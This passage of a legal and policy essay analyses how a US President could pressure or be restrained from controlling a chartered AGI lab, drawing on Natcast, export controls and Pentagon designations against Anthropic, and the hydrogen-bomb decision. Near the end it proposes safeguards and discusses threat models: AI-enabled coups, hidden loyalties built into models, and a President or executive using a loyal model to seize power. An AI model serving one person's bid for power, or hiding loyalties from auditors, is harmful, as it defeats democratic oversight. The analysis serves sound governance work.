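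They lasted seven months. On 20 August 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the Commerce Department that Natcast's creation had been illegal. Five days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Natcast's chief executive to end the relationship, a letter that, according to Work Shift, "effectively dissolved the organization". The department called the agreement void and its terms unenforceable. By then Natcast had drawn $50 million, less than 1% of the total.

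The legal argument rests on the Government Corporation Control Act's rule that an agency needs specific authorisation from Congress to create a corporation. The Justice Department's opinion makes that argument in three parts:

- Congress had not authorised Natcast. A reference to a public-private consortium was too general, especially as another part of the same law expressly told the energy secretary to establish a nonprofit foundation.
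- The Commerce Department had established Natcast, even though private citizens signed the papers. An agency cannot get around the Act by having other people incorporate a body that it could not incorporate itself.
- Natcast acted as an agency. It existed to do the department's work with the department's money, and had no private funding when it began. The opinion relies here on the Supreme Court's 2015 Amtrak ruling.

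The first two parts are persuasive, but Commerce's conclusion that the contract was void is harder to accept. The opinion says only that an illegal creation could affect the department's contracts "under certain circumstances". The Office of Legal Counsel had also changed its mind. It had earlier advised informally that the plan was lawful, but that the question was close and the legal risk serious. No court has ruled on either view.

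Natcast's board discussed suing but decided against it, according to an article posted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The article quotes an unnamed person saying that chip companies were afraid of losing their own subsidies if they spoke out. This is weak evidence, but it would explain why an organisation with $7.4 billion at stake did not test the government's theory in court. An AGI nonprofit would look for allies among companies that need federal contracts, export licences and electricity, and those companies might be just as cautious.

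Congress could easily avoid Natcast's first problem by naming the corporation in the statute. A footnote in the opinion raises, but does not resolve, a second problem that good drafting might not remove. Keeping a lot of control over Natcast might break the Act in another way, but if Commerce kept too little, a private body that no official supervised might control Congress's money, which could violate the limits on delegation. The delegation objection seems weak for a body that only funds and performs research, because the private nondelegation cases concern power over other people. Still, the footnote shows that government lawyers could challenge an AGI nonprofit for being under either too much government control or too little.

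### What decided the outcome

Those who won in court mostly showed that the administration had skipped a particular step. In Aviel's case the step was a vote by a lawful board, and in Abramowitz's it was approval by a separate board. The administration had also failed to give Lisa Cook proper notice or to give the atmospheric research centre's contractor reasons. All four got court orders while they still held their positions or soon after losing them. The Institute of Peace's directors made the broader claim that Congress had made them independent, and they lost control again in less than six weeks.

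A procedural victory lasts only until the administration completes the step it skipped. In Aviel's case, the Senate must confirm new directors, which could take many months.

In the other cases, law had little effect on the outcome, which depended on funding at the Corporation for Public Broadcasting and Natcast and on resignations at Amtrak and the Smithsonian. Private incorporation did little to protect Natcast because nearly all its money came from one department. Only the Smithsonian and Natcast had either a large endowment or a board that the President played no part in choosing, so these cases offer little evidence about the best-protected kind of chartered nonprofit.

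The sample is also biased because it includes only bodies that a President attacked. Others with similar charters may have been left alone because of their legal form or because nobody in the White House cared about them. All the cases involve one President, whose party controlled both houses of Congress throughout 2025. Most of the bodies were small, he wanted to shrink or close several of them, and none held a strategic technology. A President would try harder to control an AGI lab, and judges would probably defer to him more on national security. But he would also need the lab's researchers to keep working, which would give them more influence than the staff of a grant-making foundation had.

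The delays look even less useful for a lab that holds a finished model. DOGE staff were inside the Institute of Peace within days of the first dismissals, and Judge Howell ruled two months later. She could return the building to the directors, but if it had held the only copy of a frontier model, the new managers could have copied the model long before then, and a court order could not reliably have undone the copying.

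## How can a President direct a project without firing anyone?

A President can put heavy pressure on an AGI project whose leaders he cannot dismiss, because the project still needs money, chips, customers and permission to share its models with foreigners. He can also slow the release of appropriated money and classify the project's research. Most of these powers are better suited to stopping work than to starting it. But if a charter lets the President direct military work, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did, he can order the project to go ahead with that work over its leaders' objections.

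### The 2025 accountability order

In February 2025 President Trump signed *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), an order that gives the White House more control over agencies that Congress had made independent. Its sections on regulations, spending and legal opinions do not all cover the same bodies.

The 2025 order's section on regulations covers government corporations. The order uses the definition of "agency" in Title 44 of the U.S. Code, which includes any "Government corporation" or "Government controlled corporation" in the executive branch. The section changed little for these corporations because they already fell under the 1993 rules, which require most agencies to send significant draft rules to the White House budget office before publishing them. Independent regulatory agencies such as the FTC had been exempt, and the 2025 order ended that exemption except for the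 Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

Because the definition comes from a statute, the model corporation's disclaimer of agency status might work here, as it might for the Administrative Procedure Act. But the President could issue another order with a broader definition.

White House review would matter mainly if the corporation wrote rules for private labs, because the budget office could delay its licensing standards or insist on changes. A decision to start or refuse one of the corporation's own training runs is not a regulation, so the directors would not have to submit it. The review does not cover government-owned laboratories run by contractors, such as Los Alamos, but the Energy Department controls those by contract.

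The order's spending section lets the budget office stop independent regulatory agencies from using appropriated money for particular activities, where the law allows. Other sections let the office set performance standards for the heads of these agencies and require their chairmen to consult the White House regularly. These rules cover only the agencies on a statutory list and similar ones that Congress designates as independent regulatory agencies. The list includes one government corporation, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Congress could therefore keep an AGI corporation out of these rules by not calling it an independent regulatory agency, although lawmakers might want to use that label to signal that the President should keep away.

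The section on legal opinions is a greater threat to a lab that only does research. It makes the President's and the attorney general's views on the law binding on all executive-branch employees in their official work. Suppose the charter forbids large training runs until outside reviewers accept a safety case, and the attorney general advises that Energy Department scientists count as outside reviewers. Directors who counted as executive-branch employees could not officially take the opposite view without permission. If they refused to start a run because they thought the review was inadequate, the President could accuse them of neglect of duty, a ground for dismissal even under a for-cause clause.

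A court would not have to accept the attorney general's reading, and the order cannot change the charter. The order also does not bind the directors of a private nonprofit, who are outside the executive branch.

The President also has some control over a wholly owned government corporation through its yearly budget, which the U.S. Code lets him revise before it goes to Congress. The model corporation could probably avoid this revision because it has private investors. Even a wholly owned corporation can keep spending money that another law lets it spend, so the revision matters most to a lab that needs new appropriations for each generation of chips.

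### Contracts and emergency orders

The President can also influence a project through what the government buys. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that followed two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Such an order gives a developer that sells the same model to everyone a reason to change it for all its customers. An AGI lab with its own income could turn down the government's business, but the contractor at a federal research centre could not, because the sponsor pays for nearly all its work.

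The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress renews every few years, limits a company's freedom to refuse government work. It lets the President require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before all others. Wilful refusal is a crime. The President could use the Act to put the military ahead of other customers for a lab's computing time. He could also use its power to allocate scarce materials to send the lab's chips to a more cooperative rival.

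Whether the President could make a lab build something new is less clear. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject a priority order for a product it does not supply, or for one it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A lab that kept its most capable model to itself would therefore have a reasonable defence, while one that sold access to the public would find it harder to refuse the armed forces.

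The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, but then chose other measures. No court has decided whether a priority order can make a developer remove the restrictions on its model.

### Government shares

In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which made it Intel's largest shareholder. Strada notes in *The Shareholder President* that no legislation authorised the deal and that the government set no date for selling its stake. The money came from support the government had already promised Intel under existing programmes. Shortly before the deal, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign over alleged ties to China.

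The government's stake in Intel gives the President little control on paper, because the government took no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters. Strada worries more about the government being both shareholder and regulator. He imagines a President who has boasted of his investment in a chemical company. When the SEC starts to investigate whether the company hid a cancer risk, the President tells the SEC's chairman to drop the case or be fired.

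Strada wrote before *Slaughter* and could only predict that the Supreme Court would let a President do this to independent agencies. An AGI lab with the government as a shareholder would now have to expect friendlier regulators if it did what the President wanted.

A "golden share" gives its holder a veto over particular decisions, whatever the size of the stake. In June 2025 the Trump administration demanded one as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel. US Steel needs the President's consent to move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, cut promised investments, shift production abroad or close certain plants early. He also names one of its directors.

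In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The company dropped the plan after the commerce secretary told its chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to veto it.

A golden share in an AGI lab could require the President's consent before the lab paused a training run, deleted a model or moved a data centre overseas. Trump could demand a golden share in US Steel because federal law lets a President block foreign takeovers that threaten national security. For sensitive technologies, the government can also review smaller foreign investments that come with a board seat or access to technical information. Bostrom's plan for an AGI company with shareholders all over the world could therefore give a President an opening to demand a golden share, if some foreign shareholders wanted a say in running the company.

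Congress could use the charter to forbid special government shares. If the government needed to own ordinary shares, independent trustees could vote them in a trust. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York used such a trust after the 2008 rescue of the insurer AIG, when the government's stake carried 77.9% of the votes.

### The export order against Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a private company, and the government appoints none of its directors. In 2026 two departments used their powers over exports and purchasing against it.

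On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered access by any foreign person to the company's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, including access by Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

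The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. That rule is a weak basis for a ban on all foreigners.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export at all. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, explains that a user receives the model's answer but not its code or weights (the numbers it learned in training). The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to bring such access under the law. The department's best argument is that a rival could collect enough answers to train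 an imitation, but its own rules do not treat potential access to a technology as a release of it.

Anthropic obeyed the directive but disagreed with it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the evidence it had seen showed a narrow way around the safeguards, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

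The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or it decides Anthropic has not kept its promises.

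One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the controls before a court ruled on them. Such lawsuits are difficult because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that saved the atmospheric research centre's supercomputer. A challenger has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

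A nonprofit AGI lab with no customers would still be vulnerable to a letter like this. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, and those who handle a model's weights receive the technology itself. The department's legal argument is therefore stronger against a lab's staff than it was against Anthropic's customers. The letter could stop much of a lab's research while its directors stayed in office. It could not directly make them approve a training run, but the President could offer to withdraw the letter if they did.

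Other developers may comply without receiving a letter. That same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not think the process was "optimal".

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designations

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) mentions speculation that the Commerce Department singled out Anthropic because of its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. That dispute was about contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

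On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes meant for suppliers that might let someone sabotage or spy on government systems.

Anthropic sued in two courts, alleging in both that the government was illegally retaliating against it. A federal trial judge in California suspended one designation in March and ruled in August that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Axios expected the government to appeal.

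The other designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Judges Katsas and Rao, who had disagreed about Sara Aviel's dismissal, both questioned at the May hearing whether the court could second-guess Hegseth.

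On 25 September the court upheld this designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The practical effect is narrower than Hegseth's announcement. When the courts were similarly split in the spring, MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts but could still work for other agencies. Military contractors could use Claude, except in their work for the Pentagon.

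An AGI lab with an endowment could survive without military customers. It might not survive the wider ban Hegseth announced, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have Pentagon contracts and supply much of the computing power that AI companies rent.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning is a more lasting problem. Every developer can influence its own models, and a board that the President does not control could do so in ways he dislikes. If Congress protected a lab's directors so that they could refuse him, the Pentagon could cite that independence as the reason the lab is a risk.

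Private status did help Anthropic in California, because private companies have First Amendment rights against the government. A government corporation probably could not make the same argument, since it would be part of the government punishing it.

### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

A President could not easily use any of these powers to force an unwilling lab to start a training run. President Harry Truman had a more direct power over the Atomic Energy Commission in 1950, because Congress had written it into the commission's founding statute.

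The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the five civilian commissioners staggered five-year terms after an initial period. It let the President remove them "for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but did not expressly limit removal to those grounds. In 1903 the Supreme Court had held that the same words did not stop a President from dismissing a customs official, who had no fixed term, for other reasons. In *Humphrey's Executor* it held that FTC commissioners, who had fixed terms, could be removed only on the listed grounds. A court in 1950 would probably have protected the atomic energy commissioners too.

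But the Act gave the President considerable power over the work itself. Besides requiring his yearly "express consent and direction" for making weapons and letting him order their delivery to the armed forces, it gave him four other powers:

- At least once a year he decided how much fissionable material, such as plutonium, the commission would produce.
- He could order the commission to let the armed forces make their own atomic weapons.
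- If a committee of military officers objected to a decision, the war or navy secretary could take the dispute to the President, whose decision was final.
- He appointed the general manager who ran the commission's operations, with the Senate's consent.

In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his fellow commissioners to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which might be up to a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The commission asked its scientific advisers what they thought.

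*General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb* (Oppenheimer, 1949) gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. None of the eight advisers at the meeting supported such an effort. Six wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally, and warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it.

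*Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), which the commissioners sent to Truman in November, shows that they were divided. Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, opposed the project, as did Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about arms control, then build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. The commission normally decided for itself whether to develop a new weapon, after consulting the Defense Department. But the commissioners thought this weapon was too consequential, and told Truman that "this decision is one for the President".

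The military, by contrast, supported developing the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The United States Military Position* (1949) called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. On 31 January 1950, Truman announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that he had directed the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In a letter to Lilienthal that day, Truman (1950) told the commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible and to set the pace and scale of the work jointly with the Defense Department.

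The commission did as Truman asked. In July he requested $260 million for new plants, and Congress provided it in September. The United States tested its first full-scale thermonuclear device in November 1952. Truman did not fire anyone. Lilienthal left two weeks after the decision, but he had already planned to go.

Truman's announcement cited only his responsibility as commander in chief, but the 1946 Act gave him a firmer legal basis. The clause on consent and direction clearly covered making a hydrogen bomb. It is less clear whether it covered research, which the Act authorised in a separate clause. Even if it did not, the military could have used its right of appeal to bring the dispute to Truman for a final decision.

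Protection from dismissal would not have helped the commissioners much if they had refused. Ignoring an order that the statute allows the President to give looks like neglect of duty, so he would probably have had cause to remove them.

An AGI corporation's charter that reserved military decisions to the President could let him overrule its directors on safety. Suppose the directors reject a training run as unsafe, and the President replies that the armed forces need the resulting model. If the run counts as a military matter, he can order it and has grounds to dismiss directors who disobey.

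The hydrogen bomb was plainly military, and the commission could see no peacetime use for it. The same AGI model, however, could help to design drugs and plan a bombing campaign. A broad military clause could therefore let the President control almost all of the corporation's training runs.

The charter could be more precise than the 1946 Act, which combined consent and direction in one phrase. A right to consent would let the President stop a military project but not start one, which would take a right to direct. Congress could give him only the right to consent to training runs for the military, and let him direct the armed forces' use of models that the corporation had already approved. Congress would also have to avoid any equivalent of the clause that let the armed forces make their own atomic weapons, because for AGI that would be an order to hand over a copy of the model.

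If the charter did not mention military decisions, a President could still claim to act as commander in chief. Truman tried this in 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurrence that a President's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. A charter that expressly denied the President the power to order training runs would therefore give the directors a better defence than one that left the subject out, though judges might hesitate to enforce it during a war.

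## Which designs would still restrain the President, and who would then be accountable?

A President can now fire most of the officials who might refuse him, but he cannot cast their votes, and he needs the Senate to replace them. The designs that would still restrain him use these limits by forbidding a dangerous step until a fixed number of Senate-confirmed officials have agreed to it, so firing those who refuse would only delay the step. The delay could last for months, or for years if the Senate opposed the President, but it would be much shorter if the Senate supported him.

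### Voting rules

The Congressional Research Service lists ways Congress could limit a President's influence over a board whose members he can fire. One is a quorum rule, like the one that left the Tennessee Valley Authority's board unable to act in 2025. Another is a supermajority rule, which would require at least one vote from the other party on most such boards, because they give the President's party a bare majority.

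The wording of these rules matters because firing directors can help the President meet a threshold set as a share of the directors in office, but not one set as a fixed number of votes. Suppose the model corporation's seven directors favour a training run by four votes to three, and the statute requires the approval of two-thirds of the directors in office. Four out of seven is not enough. But if the President fires one opponent, four out of six is exactly two-thirds, and the run goes ahead. If the statute instead requires five votes in favour, firing opponents does not help him, because he still has only four.

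Boards have also tried to get around quorum rules by delegating their powers. In December 2007 the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, was about to lose two of its four members, so it delegated its powers to a group of three. One of the three left within days, and the other two decided almost 600 cases over 27 months before the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that they had no authority to do so. An AGI lab could finish several training runs in that time, so its statute should forbid the board to delegate decisions about training.

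Party balance is a weak restraint by itself, because a President can fire everyone from the other party, as Trump did at the FTC, and carry on with those who remain. It works better if the board also needs a fixed number of votes to act. If one party can hold no more than three of five seats and the board needs four votes, the President's party cannot approve anything alone. He could still look for a member of the other party who agrees with him. His lawyers might also challenge the limit on party seats by quoting Chief Justice Roberts, who wrote for the Supreme Court in *Slaughter* that Congress may not "saddle" a President with people he cannot work with.

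Rules that stop one party from acting alone can paralyse an agency. The Federal Election Commission has six seats, of which one party can hold at most three, and needs four votes to open an investigation, so it often deadlocks. The Congressional Research Service warns that an agency under such rules might not be able to act quickly, "or at all". An AGI project could limit the damage by requiring fewer votes to stop work than to start it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for decisions that the project can reverse, and supermajorities for riskier ones, such as resuming training after a pause.

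### Senate confirmation

Congress cannot appoint the directors itself, but the Senate can reject the President's nominees, and *Slaughter* left that power intact. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could also require the Senate's consent for inferior officers. Doing so for the chief safety officer would be a mistake, because the President would then appoint the officer and could probably fire them, since whoever appoints an official can normally remove them. The director of Voice of America kept his job because his dismissal needed a separate board's approval.

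A President can fill seats without the Senate in two main ways. He can name acting directors, although the D.C. Circuit held in Sara Aviel's case that the general law on acting officials does not cover boards like hers. He can also make appointments while the Senate is in recess, and those appointees may serve for almost two years. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that a recess of less than ten days is normally too short for such appointments. The Senate can avoid longer recesses by meeting for a few minutes every few days.

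A cooperative Senate is the bigger weakness. In September 2025, the Senate's Republican majority changed the chamber's practice so it could confirm nominees in groups, then confirmed 48 in a single vote.

### Procedures and reports

The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. Congress could require a safety case and a waiting period before each large training run, and have the chief safety officer report directly to its committees.

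Hastings-Woodhouse would add a special inspector general with technical expertise, modelled on those Congress created for the 2008 bank rescue and for reconstruction in Afghanistan. Staff and contractors could also file formal objections, which a panel would have to resolve. A representative could argue the case on behalf of an employee who wanted to stay anonymous.

However, a President can fire inspectors general. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general, partly because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again.

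Another model is the law on covert operations, which requires the President to approve each one in writing and inform the congressional intelligence committees. A similar rule for an AGI project would give staff a reason to refuse spoken orders and make it harder for the President to deny having given an order.

Someone also has to be able to enforce these procedures. Individual members of Congress usually cannot sue over a broken law, and a citizen who fears a dangerous model would struggle to show the concrete injury that courts require. Private investors would have a better chance if the corporation spent their money on a run that its charter forbade.

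### Several people's consent to use a model

In the Forethought proposal for an international project, each founding member holds part of the encrypted model, and nobody can decrypt it unless two-thirds of them agree. A US project could do something similar with secret sharing, in which engineers split the decryption key into shares so that, for example, any four out of seven reconstruct it, while three reveal nothing.

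Directors, the chief safety officer and the contractor that runs the data centres could hold shares, but members of Congress probably could not, because that would give them a veto over executive decisions.

Shared keys restrain a President only if the people holding them may lawfully refuse him. American nuclear forces require two people to act together to launch a missile. This rule guards against a rogue officer, but it does not allow the officers to refuse a lawful order from the President, who alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

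A President can also keep replacing people until he finds one who agrees. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, but the next official in line carried out the order the same evening. The refusals still caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned the following August.

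### Splitting the work between bodies

Congress could also leave research to a private nonprofit or a contractor and keep regulation and military work in government departments. The nonprofit or contractor would not need regulatory power to refuse a training run.

The bills before Congress in late 2026 would leave regulation with officials the President can fire. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put mandatory testing in the Energy Department (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

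The three Commerce bills differ in how much they would leave to the government. MONITOR would require approval before a company released an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let a Commerce Department office limit how fast the companies' models grow in capability. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent organisations for testing, which could make it harder for a commerce secretary to invent a safety reason for blocking a lab the President disliked.

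None of this would stop the President from paying another lab to do a run that the research body had refused, and his own appointees would regulate that lab.

### A lapse clause

If a court ruled against the directors' protection from removal, the voting rules above would survive, because courts normally strike out only the invalid clause. The corporation would also keep its powers, unless the statute had a clause ending them in that event.

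Courts would probably respect such a clause. The law at issue in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) gave the Comptroller General a role in spending cuts, with a fallback that required Congress to vote on the cuts if a court struck down his role. The law's defenders asked the Supreme Court to preserve his role by instead striking down an older statute that let Congress remove him. The Court refused and applied the fallback. In 2020, Justice Kavanaugh wrote for three justices that courts should normally follow a clause that says which parts of a law stand or fall together.

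In *Slaughter*, Roberts told the dissenters that they could argue in a suitable case that Congress would have preferred no agency to one whose members the President can fire at will. A lapse clause would help to show that Congress had this preference.

The lapse clause would also avoid what Justice Gorsuch calls a "ratchet effect", in which a President vetoes any attempt to take powers back. The clause is already law when the dispute begins, so Congress does not need to pass a new bill that he could veto. An expiry date would work similarly, because the President would have to persuade Congress to renew the corporation's powers.

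If the powers lapse only after a court ruling, the clause does nothing unless somebody sues. If they lapse whenever the President fires a director without cause, his lawyers could argue that Congress is punishing him for using a constitutional power. It would be safer for the powers to lapse when too many seats have been empty for too long, whatever the reason. But this would also let a President who disliked the project end it by firing the directors and nominating nobody.

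The powers might lapse, but the trained models and chips would still exist. If Congress did not specify in the statute who should keep them, they would probably end up with a department that the President controls. Congress would need to require the models to stay encrypted until it passed a new law, and make sure that no single department could decrypt them.

### The redesigned model corporation

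The model corporation would have a better chance of restraining a President with these terms:

- It trains and studies models. It has no authority over private labs and runs no military operations.
- Five directors govern it on staggered six-year terms. The President appoints them with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. They elect their own chair, as the FTC's commissioners originally did.
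- The private investors lose their two board seats, which were probably unconstitutional. They get two observers, who can see the board's papers but cannot vote.
- Four directors must vote for any large training run, any release of a model and any change to whose orders a model obeys. The board may not delegate these decisions.
- Only the board can appoint or dismiss the chief executive and the chief safety officer. The safety officer can pause work, and four directors can overrule the pause.
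- Stored models are encrypted. The five directors, the safety officer and the data-centre contractor each hold one share of the key, and it takes four shares to decrypt a model. If a director leaves, a federal court keeps the share until the Senate confirms a successor.
- If fewer than four directors are in office, the contractor must shut down all running copies of the models.
- The President must put any order to the corporation in writing, and it goes to Congress within 48 hours.
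- Nobody may train a model for the federal government to put one person's orders above the law.
- If fewer than four directors hold office for 180 days, the corporation's authority to train models and its unspent money lapse. Its models stay encrypted until Congress passes a new law.

Congress could still give the directors for-cause removal protection, in case a court decides that research is not an exercise of executive power, but none of the other terms depends on that protection.

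### A test of personal loyalty

Suppose the corporation already has a powerful model, which its staff use for research. The President orders the staff to retrain it so that it obeys him personally, even when he breaks the law. The directors object, and he fires all five. Retraining a model takes far less computing power than building it, so a rule that covered only large training runs would not cover the retraining.

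| Safeguard | First day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-vote rule | Nobody can lawfully approve the retraining | No change | New directors can vote, if the Senate has confirmed at least four |
| Senate confirmation | The President cannot lawfully replace the board | Hearings may have begun | A friendly Senate has probably filled the seats |
| Party limit | No effect | Limits his choice of nominees | He needs one vote from outside his party |
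| Board's control of senior staff | Chief executive and safety officer can refuse and keep their jobs | He may have tried to fire them, and they may be suing | A new board can dismiss them |
| Encrypted storage | Two remaining shares cannot decrypt the model | No change | New directors hold enough shares |
| Automatic shutdown | Contractor turns off the running copies | Copies stay off | Copies can run again under a new board |
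| Written orders | Staff can ask for a signed order | Congress has the order and can hold hearings | Voters may know about it before the next election |
| Ban on personal loyalty | Staff have a legal reason to refuse | Whistleblowers can cite it | It binds the new board too |
| Lapse clause | No effect | No effect | Authority and money have lapsed if the seats stayed empty for 180 days |

The shutdown matters most on the first day, when the contractor would have to shut the computers down before the President's people arrived. A computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so someone who takes over the data centre might be able to copy a running model. The contractor might hesitate, because an unnecessary shutdown would be expensive and it may want other federal contracts. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring the computers to shut down automatically unless at least four directors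 regularly confirmed that they were still in office.

During the first month, the President would probably try to get around the empty board. He could name acting directors and claim, as the Justice Department did in Aviel's case, that his duty to see that the laws are carried out allows it. The chief executive could challenge this in court and would have a reasonable chance of winning. But Aviel waited 37 days for her first court order, and in that time an acting board could have ordered the contractor to turn the computers back on. The key shares would still help if the contractor had shut down every copy and the court kept the directors' five shares.

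The President might also take the idea to a private lab, where the corporation's voting rules would not apply. The ban on personal loyalty therefore covers every model that anyone trains for the federal government.

After a year, the outcome depends mainly on the Senate. If it has refused to confirm new directors, the lapse clause has ended the corporation's authority and the model is still encrypted. If it has confirmed four people who will do what the President wants, only the ban on personal loyalty still restrains him. The ban would make it unlawful for the board to approve the retraining, but the Justice Department answers to the President and might not enforce it. The new directors could also order the retraining in secret. Outside auditors would then have to detect a loyalty that the model's owners did not want them to find, which nobody can yet do reliably.

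### The case against insulation

The main objection to insulating a project from presidential control is that it obscures who is responsible. Chief Justice Roberts raised this objection against independent agencies, and Justice Alito raised it against private regulators. Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that under presidential control, voters "know whom to blame—and whom to fire".

Roberts's other objection is that insulation shifts power to Congress, and he quotes a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, then a law professor. The political influence that remains belongs to committee chairs, who control budgets and hold hearings. Kagan, now on the Supreme Court, dissented in *Slaughter*. She can consistently doubt that insulation produces neutral government and still think that the Constitution lets Congress choose it.

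Gorsuch cites William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 ruling, as an example of how political a protected official can be. Humphrey was a former Republican congressman with close ties to the timber industry, which the FTC had investigated, and Gorsuch thinks he got the job mainly through party loyalty. An AGI board might likewise fill up with former lab executives or allies of the senators who controlled its confirmations.

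Even a board of experts would have to make political judgements. Its members could use their expertise to estimate the chance that a training run would end in disaster, but not to decide how much risk the country should accept to stay ahead of China. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to confine the project's Board to technical safety and leave strategy to others, but acknowledges that there is no clear line between the two areas.

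### The case against control by one person

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways AI could help someone seize power without the many people a coup has always needed. A leader could openly build AI systems loyal to him, someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that others trust, or a small group could keep the most powerful capabilities to itself. They recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties and giving several independent groups access to the same capabilities.

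This weakens Roberts's argument. Voters can punish a President only if they know what he did and if another fair election takes place. Secrecy could keep them from knowing, and a President who controlled a loyal AGI might be able to prevent a fair election. A President in a second term cannot stand again, so voters could punish only his party. Gorsuch joined Roberts's opinion but wrote that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing" and warned against gathering too many powers in one person's hands.

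The people who run the lab could also abuse their control of it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical company executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next AI system and gradually uses it to gain power. The unelected chief executive of an AGI corporation that Congress had insulated from presidential control could do the same, and the President might find it hard to intervene.

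Insulation from the President is safer when it protects officials who can only refuse to act. The redesigned corporation therefore lets the safety officer pause work but requires four directors to approve a dangerous step. Neither the President nor the chief executive can release or retrain a model alone. The President could fire directors who abused their power.

Responsibility would also be fairly clear. A President who disagreed with the board could not claim that he lacked the power to remove it. If the seats then stayed empty, voters could see whether he had failed to nominate anyone or the Senate had refused to confirm his choices. The Senate would gain power, much as Kagan predicted. That drawback seems acceptable for decisions that could put elections at risk, just as the Constitution gives Congress, not the President, the power to declare war. It would not be acceptable for the corporation's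 everyday research, so the four-vote rule should cover only a few decisions.
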